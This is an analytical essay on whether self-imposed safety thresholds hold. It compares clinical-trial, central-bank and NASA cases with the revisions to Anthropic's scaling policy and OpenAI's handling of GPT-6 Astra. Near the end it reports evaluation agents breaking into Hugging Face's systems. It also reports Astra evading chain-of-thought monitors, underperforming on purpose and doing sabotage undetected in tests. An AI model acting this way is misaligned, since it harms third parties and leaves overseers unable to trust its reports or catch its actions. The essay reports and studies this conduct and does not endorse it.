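Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The editors' replies show how people can reinterpret a rule without changing its text. The *New England Journal* wrote that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were more of an issue for the people who oversee the registries. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* called pre-specification important but "not an altar at which to worship", and argued that outcomes chosen at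 the start can turn out to be wrong. That is a fair point, but CONSORT already lets researchers change outcomes and asks only that they disclose the change.

The *New England Journal* also suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. Similarly, a reader who wants to know whether an AI company kept to its framework has to compare the system card, a long technical report, with a policy that may have changed since the last model. If the company has not published its pass marks, as OpenAI has not, the reader cannot check whether the model met them.

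Registration seems to have worked in one of these studies and failed in the other, most likely because of who oversaw it. The heart institute helped run nearly 80 percent of its later trials through cooperative agreements and wanted registration to succeed. At the journals, enforcement fell to editors, who gained little from it.

### Unemployment thresholds at two central banks

A threshold based on the unemployment rate is quick to check. In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it expected to keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, provided that the inflation outlook stayed under control. Unemployment was then 7.7 percent. The Fed described the threshold as consistent with its earlier guidance that interest rates would stay very low until at least mid-2015.

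Unemployment fell below the Fed's 6.5 percent threshold more than a year before that date. It was 6.7 percent in March 2014, when the Fed dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information instead, and 6.3 percent in April. The Fed first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent.

The Bank of England had a similar experience, but more quickly. In August 2013, with unemployment at 7.8 percent, it said that it would not raise its rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent, with three escape clauses covering forecast inflation, the public's expectations of inflation, and financial stability. It did not expect unemployment to reach 7 percent until 2016. By January 2014 the official figure was 7.1 percent, and in February the Bank replaced the threshold with a broader judgment about how much spare capacity the economy had. Unemployment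 fell below 7 percent that spring, but the Bank did not raise its rate until November 2017.

Both banks kept their promise, which was to hold rates low "at least" until unemployment reached the threshold. They had explained that crossing it would make them think again and would not automatically lead to a rise. But the threshold became a poor guide to what would happen next, because unemployment, which the banks had chosen as a stand-in for slack in the economy, fell for other reasons. In the United States many people had stopped looking for work, and in Britain firms were hiring although output per worker was barely growing. Inflation stayed low in both countries over the next two years, which suggests that the officials were right to wait.

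A capability threshold is also an indirect measure of danger, and forecasts of AI progress have often been too slow. When a model reaches a threshold years early, the danger may have arrived early or the threshold may have been a poor measure of it. Those who would have to pay for the response will prefer the second explanation, and the central banks' experience shows that they will sometimes be right. But the public could judge the banks' decision within a couple of years by looking at inflation. If an AI company replaces a threshold because the old one measured the wrong thing, there may be no comparable figure, and the first clear sign of a mistake could be the harm itself.

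### Foam strikes on the Space Shuttle

A criterion fixed in advance can fail even when it is clearly worded and its indicator is well chosen, as NASA's rule about debris did. The space shuttle's design specification required that the vehicle shed no debris during launch that could endanger it, and cameras filmed the launches. Yet foam insulation came off the external fuel tank on the first flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles afterwards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions for which it had pictures.

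NASA never repealed the requirement. It repaired the tiles after each flight, and over the years staff came to see foam strikes as a maintenance matter that affected how quickly an orbiter could fly again. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the booster rockets during the launch of *Atlantis*. Managers decided not to class the strike as an in-flight anomaly, which would have called for a resolution before the next launch, and asked for an analysis instead. Two more shuttles launched before anyone had finished the analysis. The second was *Columbia*, and foam from the same part of the tank struck its left wing in January 2003. The shuttle broke up during its return to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

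Vaughan describes much the same process at the same agency in her account of the *Challenger* O-rings, and the Board itself drew the parallel. NASA had been through a public inquiry into how it came to accept a known fault, and within two decades it had accepted another. Knowing this history protected staff little better than Levari's warning protected the students judging dots.

The parallel with AI is close in that NASA wrote the rule, flew the missions and judged whether a breach mattered. The Board stressed that NASA was also under schedule pressure, because it had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. But NASA had physical evidence from every flight, including damaged tiles that people could count, which is more than most AI evaluators have. AI companies, however, have mostly changed their thresholds by publishing new versions, which outsiders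 can read and criticize. NASA's practice moved away from its rule while the text stayed the same for more than 20 years, which is harder to notice.

### What the cases that held have in common

| Case | Who could check | Cost of keeping to it | What happened | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring criteria | Experimenters, immediately | Almost none | Held | Pass marks set before testing |
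| Heart trials after 2000 | The funder, which helped run most of them | Publishing a null result | Mostly held, though the cause is uncertain | Outside evaluators who work inside a company |
| Outcomes in five journals | Anyone with hours to spare per trial | A few sentences | Often gave way | System cards |
| Unemployment thresholds | Anyone, every month | Perhaps raising rates too early | Banks kept the promise and dropped the number | Benchmarks that models pass early |
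| Shuttle debris rule | NASA staff, from launch pictures | Grounding the fleet | Gave way | A halt in development |

Making compliance easy helps, but it was not enough at the journals, where researchers skipped even a short disclosure because nobody made them write it. NASA could easily check for breaches, since the evidence of each one was on film, and that was not enough either. The heart trials did better, even though a null result is a disappointing end to years of work for the investigators. Their results could be checked against a public record, and their funder had both the information and the authority to object.

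Making a criterion public matters even if the criterion is later abandoned. When the central banks gave up their numbers, they had to explain themselves, because economists and journalists knew exactly what those numbers had been. NASA went two decades without explaining itself because few outsiders were asking.

In none of these cases did a company with rivals stop its main business because of a rule it had written for itself. The shuttle is the closest case, and there the rule failed. Thresholds that require a company to add safeguards while it keeps selling the model look more like the cases where following the rule meant giving up less, and for those a public record and a motivated checker might well be enough. For thresholds that require a halt, the cases give little reason to trust a promise that only the company enforces.

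These cases are a biased selection, because criteria that hold do not attract inquiries. Airline pilots routinely divert because of published weather limits, even though diverting costs their employers money and passengers complain, and hardly anyone studies it. But airlines do not write those limits on their own, and a pilot who ignores them can lose their license.

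## Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and had issued eight more versions by July 2026. The policy is a useful test of precommitment because Anthropic has acted on its own thresholds twice. In May 2025 it added the safeguards the policy required. In November 2026, less than nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it announced that it had met a much more serious threshold.

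### The promise and the ways out of it

The first version, from 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given ability. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more. If a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards in place, the company would pause training and release until it had stronger ones. In May 2025, the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

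Anthropic could get out of its commitments by invoking an escape clause or by rewriting the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI, compares the escape clauses. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help stop. From October 2024, it was enough that a rival had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. That condition would have been fairly easy to meet, because several companies release models of similar ability within months of each other.

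Rewriting the policy took longer but had no preconditions. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers all nine versions.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Sept 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | Oct 15, 2024 | Replaces preset tests with a duty to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold; allows six months between full assessments, up from three; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
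| 2.1 | Mar 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programs; splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrows the list of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | Feb 24, 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause; adds a Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | Apr 2, 2026 | Reworks the AI research threshold; notes that Anthropic may pause even where no rule calls for it |
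| 3.2 | Apr 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Reworks the AI research threshold again |

Version 2.0 was looser in some ways and stricter in another. Anthropic removed a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the threshold because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify an exact figure. It also downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help, so that reaching it would prompt more testing instead of triggering ASL-3. But Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, rather than run a set of tests and look for a failure, so doubt counted against the model.

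### ASL-3, May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model could help amateurs make biological weapons, but version 2.0 of its policy required the safeguards once it could no longer make a good enough argument that the model couldn't. Anthropic's uncertainty led to stricter safeguards, as the designers of this "cannot rule out" standard intended.

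The rule led Anthropic to develop classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what goes into and comes out of Claude and block dangerous biological and chemical content. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy from inside the company, has described the other work this required. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Others had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked questions, rule on requests for exemptions, and get the partners who sell Claude on their own platforms to run the same checks. Much of this fell to busy people with other priorities, some of whom were not worried about the risk. The published goal, backed by the company's leadership, gave the staff responsible a reason to insist. Anthropic also published a report on why it thought the safeguards were sufficient, and Karnofsky says that colleagues who later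 wanted to weaken something were reminded that they would have to explain it in the next update.

He is unsure whether this one risk deserved so much effort. His testimony is limited as evidence because he helped run the program and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Still, it is detailed, and he describes what went badly as readily as what went well.

Security went less well. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the activation, reduced the range of insiders Anthropic had to stop. The earlier text had made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new text extended it to all sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt criticized this change. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about what the old standard meant. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorized access to the weights,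 which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others read it as a lower bar, which he thinks the company probably met even without its main new security measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

So the standard was either too hard to meet or not very demanding, and Anthropic chose the easier reading a week before it had to comply. It may have been right that insiders were a minor threat. But a reader who compared its security on May 22 only with the policy in force that day would have found nothing wrong. The revision is recorded in the changelog.

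### Version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its scaling policy on February 24. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps the ASL-3 safeguards as its own commitment. It had presented protecting model weights against state-backed thieves as a requirement for its own future models, but version 3.0 makes this a recommendation to the industry.

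In place of the pledge to pause, Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are explicitly not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models the company uses only internally. In them, Anthropic must give its view of the total risk, even when it thinks its own marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

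The company still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must match them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful.

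It also removed the nearer of its two AI research thresholds, which a model would have crossed once it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to write an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the resulting risks.

### Karnofsky's case for dropping the pledge

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. He took responsibility for the change and defended it without apology.

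He was most candid about how the pledge affected the company's judgment. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. If the company had declared a threshold crossed, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

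He also thought the safeguards for the higher levels were unachievable. They amounted to protecting model weights against governments, and RAND, a policy research organization, had described the top grade of such protection as "currently not possible". He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a halt that might last years. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared, and staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope that the requirement came late. He compares this to a runner, who finishes sooner when trying for a personal best than for a world record.

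When METR sketched these policies in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, it suggested that a company using an escape clause should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. That assumed the danger would arrive at a recognizable moment. Karnofsky now thinks there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. He gives the example of ASL-3, where Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high biological risk nine months after the activation and after an expensive randomized trial. Laboratory studies are so slow that more powerful models are on sale before the results are in. He argues that a company that halted in the grey zone would look alarmist, and that some rivals would treat its halt as an opportunity.

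Karnofsky preferred to change the pledge early and explain the change, rather than keep the pledge and invoke the escape clause when the time came. He thought that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that companies can scrap such commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He also denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main goal. He said the policies were supposed to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

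Much of this is persuasive, and the point about distorted judgment applies to every threshold with a severe response. But Anthropic could have addressed that problem by keeping the consequence and giving the judgment to somebody with no stake in the answer, which is roughly how the heart trials differed from the journals in the previous section. Karnofsky replies that no established body could do that work yet and that outside review was still experimental. That is a reason to build such a body, which Anthropic has begun to do, but only after removing the consequence.

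The grey-zone argument depends on what a halt is for. Halting on ambiguous evidence is a poor way to persuade other people, but it is the right response if the aim is to avoid exposing the public to a danger that the company cannot show to be small. The 2023 wording fits the second aim better. Karnofsky replies that one company's restraint does little for the public if others carry on. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise.

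### What the critics had relied on

Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic had let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Critics thought this concession too mild. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had told him that the policy bound the company this way and that he should hold them to it. When he complained that Anthropic was breaking a looser understanding not to push AI capabilities forward, staff pointed to the RSP as the real commitment. Another critic said that people had chosen jobs because of the policy. They had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the "if-then" altogether.

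Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that a new kind of policy was always likely to change beyond recognition. A defender of the old version said its text had made the conditions for a pause perfectly clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate matter. The two were hardly separate for anyone who had relied on the promise. If the company can amend the conditions whenever it likes, a pause ultimately depends on whether its leaders think pausing is a good idea, and they would have acted on that judgment without a policy. Critics also noted that some of those leaders stood to become very rich when the company listed its shares.

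The critics conclude that a threshold achieves nothing if the company removes it before it takes effect. The lower threshold, ASL-3, did take effect and changed what Anthropic built, but the critics seem to be right about the higher ones. By Karnofsky's own account, those produced anxiety and some wasted effort, and he does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down much because of a policy like this.

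Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They had never thought a pause likely, and the escape clause had always made the pledge conditional. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and find arguments for why it didn't apply, or drop it openly and offer something in exchange, and they preferred the last option. They value the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explains in a structured way why it decided to proceed.

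But they worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the added transparency. They also think Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as a minimum safety budget or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of capability. And if the problem is that no company can act alone, they say, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

### Two restrictions that held

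In the same week, Anthropic refused to lift two other limits, its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that months later, when a critic asked what Anthropic really stood for, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed this dispute among its costly stands.

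These restrictions proved stronger than the pledge to pause, although neither was in the scaling policy and the pressure came from a government with the power to hurt the company. The argument that had just defeated the pledge also applied here, since the Pentagon could buy from a competitor and Anthropic's refusal would not prevent the surveillance or the weapons.

Part of the explanation is that a contract either permits a use or does not, so nobody had to measure anything or argue over a grey zone. To keep the restrictions, Anthropic only had to go on refusing, and it could still train new models and sell them to everyone else, whereas a pause would have put its whole business at risk. The pressure was also public, because the Pentagon had to ask for the change and everyone would have seen Anthropic agree to it. By contrast, pressure to find that a model is just below a threshold comes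 from inside a company, and outsiders may never learn of it.

People may also feel more responsible for a specific wrong done with their own product than for their share of a risk that many companies create together. This is a single episode, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have done if refusing had threatened its survival. But it fits the pattern in other fields, where limits held best when keeping them was bearable and abandoning them was easy to see.

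### The AI research threshold arrives

Anthropic rewrote the threshold it reached next more often than any other. In version 3.0, the threshold was AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By version 3.4, Anthropic would cross it if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due in large part to automated research. A doubled rate means two years' growth in one. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure combining computing power and efficiency, they would instead improve 81-fold.

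Anthropic now compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. It decided in July that a steady pace would not count, however much of it was due to AI. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed and AI tools brought it back up, AI would have doubled the pace, but the company would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may just continue. That reasoning is coherent, but the rule also lets AI take over a large part of the research without triggering the threshold.

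Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 of the policy. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) set out the company's case on misalignment as numbered claims, for example that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The report listed ways the argument could fail, such as models noticing that they were being tested, and included Claude's own review of the assessment. It also covered an unreleased system called Model 2.

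Outside evaluators then examined the risk report's section on automated research, although the policy did not yet require outside review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

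METR published a longer investigation the same day. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The threshold of two lies well inside that interval. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the policy together and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Other outsiders could not fully check this because the company had redacted much of the analysis. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster.

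By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it reported its position in filings to the US securities regulator. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, reports that on November 2 the company warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold and might rewrite the policy. It also admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that Anthropic based this statement on expected future models, and that a day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

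Anthropic declared the crossing on a forecast, when its best estimate of the current pace was still slightly under two. This gives some support to Karnofsky, since a company no longer facing a compulsory halt found it easier to admit that it had reached the threshold. The critics can answer that the admission was easy because it now required so little of the company. By Karnofsky's account, crossing the equivalent threshold under the old policy would have meant a pause or a slowdown. Under version 3.4 it meant ambitious security research, central logs of all AI development work, alignment assessments, better testing of safeguards, and outside review. Other factors, including METR's findings and the legal risk of misleading investors, also played a part, so the episode cannot settle the argument between Karnofsky and the critics.

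The testing goal shows the new system at its best. In February Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports meeting the goal on October 6 and still displays the original wording. Anyone can compare the result with the promise, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the outcome.

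On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training, was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

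Anthropic therefore slowed down without a rule requiring it to and without waiting for its rivals, which is more than many critics of version 3.0 expected. But the published policy does not state the conditions for starting training. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

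## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic had not yet reached its most serious threshold when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's framework still required a halt to development at the Critical level in August 2026, when the company concluded that a new model called Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra 27 days later.

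### The rule in 2023 and in 2025

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI would grade each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff would run the same tests on each model with and without its safeguards, and the score with safeguards would determine what OpenAI could do with the model.

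| | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Release | Score with safeguards must be medium or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Score with safeguards must be high or lower | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| Critical in cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" unaided | Does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
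| Persuasion | Tracked | Not tracked |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors review the scores, as often as an internal group decides | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the new version was looser, because OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after previously ruling out anything above medium. But the old limit applied to a model's score with safeguards in place, so it already allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model if the safeguards worked well enough. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and concludes that little changed in practice.

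The main change was in how OpenAI judged whether safeguards worked. Under the 2023 method, a model that had learned to refuse dangerous requests would score low on tests of dangerous ability even if a determined user could get around the refusals. OpenAI called the method flawed and switched to assessing each safeguard separately. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. But the new method produces a judgment instead of a score that can be compared with a published limit. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that even at the High level, for which OpenAI did list example safeguards, it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

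OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity became easier to meet when its wording changed from "all" to "many". Hardly any model could break into all software, so under the 2023 wording OpenAI might have argued that Astra fell short. Astra might still have qualified through the threshold's other route, devising novel attacks when given a broad goal, which did not change. thezvi thought the cyber thresholds were essentially unchanged, which understates the change in wording.

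OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. Under the 2023 version, a model was critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI explained in 2025 that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would instead rely on its ban on political campaigning with its products and on monitoring for misuse after release. One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and much vaguer than help with a biological weapon. thezvi objected to the rule that a harm counts only if it is immediate or impossible to remedy. He argued that people whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo the harm, so a harm that looks reversible might never be reversed.

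Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more concerned about a trend in which companies stop prioritizing a risk just as their models approach it. Her warning fairly describes creeping normalization, but it does not fit cybersecurity, where OpenAI kept the category and lowered its top threshold.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI had imagined this situation in 2023. One of the framework's two example scenarios has staff forecasting that a model will become critical in cybersecurity within six months. Training stops until safeguards can bring the risk down, and an outside auditor confirms that they do, if a qualified one can be found. (The other scenario was about persuasion.)

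In 2026 the warning came much later, when Astra already existed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that the company had concluded only the night before, after several days of evaluations, that it could not rule out Critical abilities. OpenAI tightened its security controls, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions on its own), and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

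According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI disclosed on August 18 that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity. The company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that outside organizations would take part in the rewrite, and quotes Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal."

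The large run restarted ten days later, on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. The company released it on September 3, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity functions.

The evidence for the designation came partly from a public benchmark that was no longer useful. Astra scored 100 percent at turning known flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. Experts then had it target a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

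That is a shorter list of targets than the "many" systems in the definition. OpenAI also paraphrased the definition loosely. Version 2 requires a model to work "without human intervention", while the announcement describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy. Both choices made Astra more likely to count as Critical. A company trying to avoid that classification could have required more targets or a run with no human help.

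### What the threshold caused and what Hugging Face caused

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of the models involved. The break-in came only weeks before the threshold finding, so it is easy to credit the threshold with pauses it did not cause.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
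| Pause on Astra work that missed the new security rules | August 7 | Threshold |
| Two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's | Disclosed August 18 | Hugging Face |
| Largest planned training run on hold | Until August 28 | Probably both |
| Rewrite of the framework | Announced August 18 | Both |
| Advanced cyber functions limited to testers | September 3 | Threshold |
| 11-day stop for the most capable models | Late September | A new incident |
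| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | September 28 | Alignment tests |

OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident and said it had used the time to harden its training systems. It held back the largest runs until it had set higher security standards for them. The threshold finding probably added to that delay, because those runs were for future versions of Astra.

OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 percent to computing costs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The system has also monitored all of Astra's tool use since August 7, the day of the threshold announcement.

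The monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities. A capability threshold protects only against abilities that someone has already recognized. The break-in also happened during testing, before the safeguards that OpenAI requires for release applied.

Without any framework, OpenAI would probably still have stopped some training after the Hugging Face incident. It seems less likely that the company would have told the public that an unreleased product might be exceptionally dangerous just one day after reaching that conclusion. The published threshold gave it a reason to make the announcement and a term to use in it.

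### The record against the text

OpenAI did best at declaring the crossing. It announced its doubt before it had proof, and it made the formal designation before release.

OpenAI's record on the halt is mixed. Version 2 required it to "halt further development", but it stopped only some of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Some of that work was on safeguards, which the 2023 version expressly allowed during a stop and which version 2 can't sensibly be read to forbid.

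Whether this was a breach depends on when the obligation began. If it began with the formal designation on September 1, the halt lasted no time, because OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. If it began when OpenAI could no longer rule out a crossing, everything except safety work should have stopped on August 7. Version 2 leaves the starting point open, so OpenAI can claim that it complied and a critic can claim that it didn't. Version 2 does require extra safeguards during the development of a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, and OpenAI did add some.

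OpenAI wrote the Critical safeguards only after it had the model. It had expected to update the Preparedness Framework first, but no update appeared in the almost 16 months after version 2. In May 2026 it published a companion document on its legal duties, and in that announcement OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. It did not announce the rewrite until August 18, eleven days after the warning about Astra. The nearest thing to a Critical standard is a passage in the September 1 announcement, which requires safeguards that robustly stop malicious users from developing attacks with Astra and that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The large training run had been going for four days when this passage was published.

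The people who set this standard knew which model had to pass it and which safeguards were available, like the participants in the hiring experiments who saw the applicant first. In OpenAI's defense, a detailed list of safeguards written in 2025 might have relied too heavily on isolating models from the internet, which the company learned in July 2026 is not enough on its own. But it could have fixed the required result in advance and left the method open, for example by stating the largest share of attempted attacks allowed to get past the combined safeguards.

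OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient was also its own. The announcements of August 7, September 1 and September 3 do not mention the Safety Advisory Group or say who made the final decision. OpenAI had outside testers attack the safeguards, but the announcements include no outside verdict on whether they were good enough. Version 2 also requires OpenAI to set a pass mark for each safeguard. The September 1 post reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but gives no pass mark. (Other safeguards stand behind the refusals, so the remaining 8.5 percent would not all succeed.)

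In 2023 OpenAI set up a Preparedness team to run the evaluations and report monthly to its leaders and board. The *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026 (covered in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team still exists.

The release was predictable. In 2025 thezvi wrote that OpenAI planned to keep releasing models that crossed the High or even the Critical threshold, with safeguards he thought would be inadequate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, gives some support to his concern. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could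 deliberately underperform on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better behaved overall. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because version 2 requires the case for a model's safeguards to hold up even if the model proves able to undermine them. The overview does not explain how OpenAI's case meets that requirement, beyond treating good alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer.

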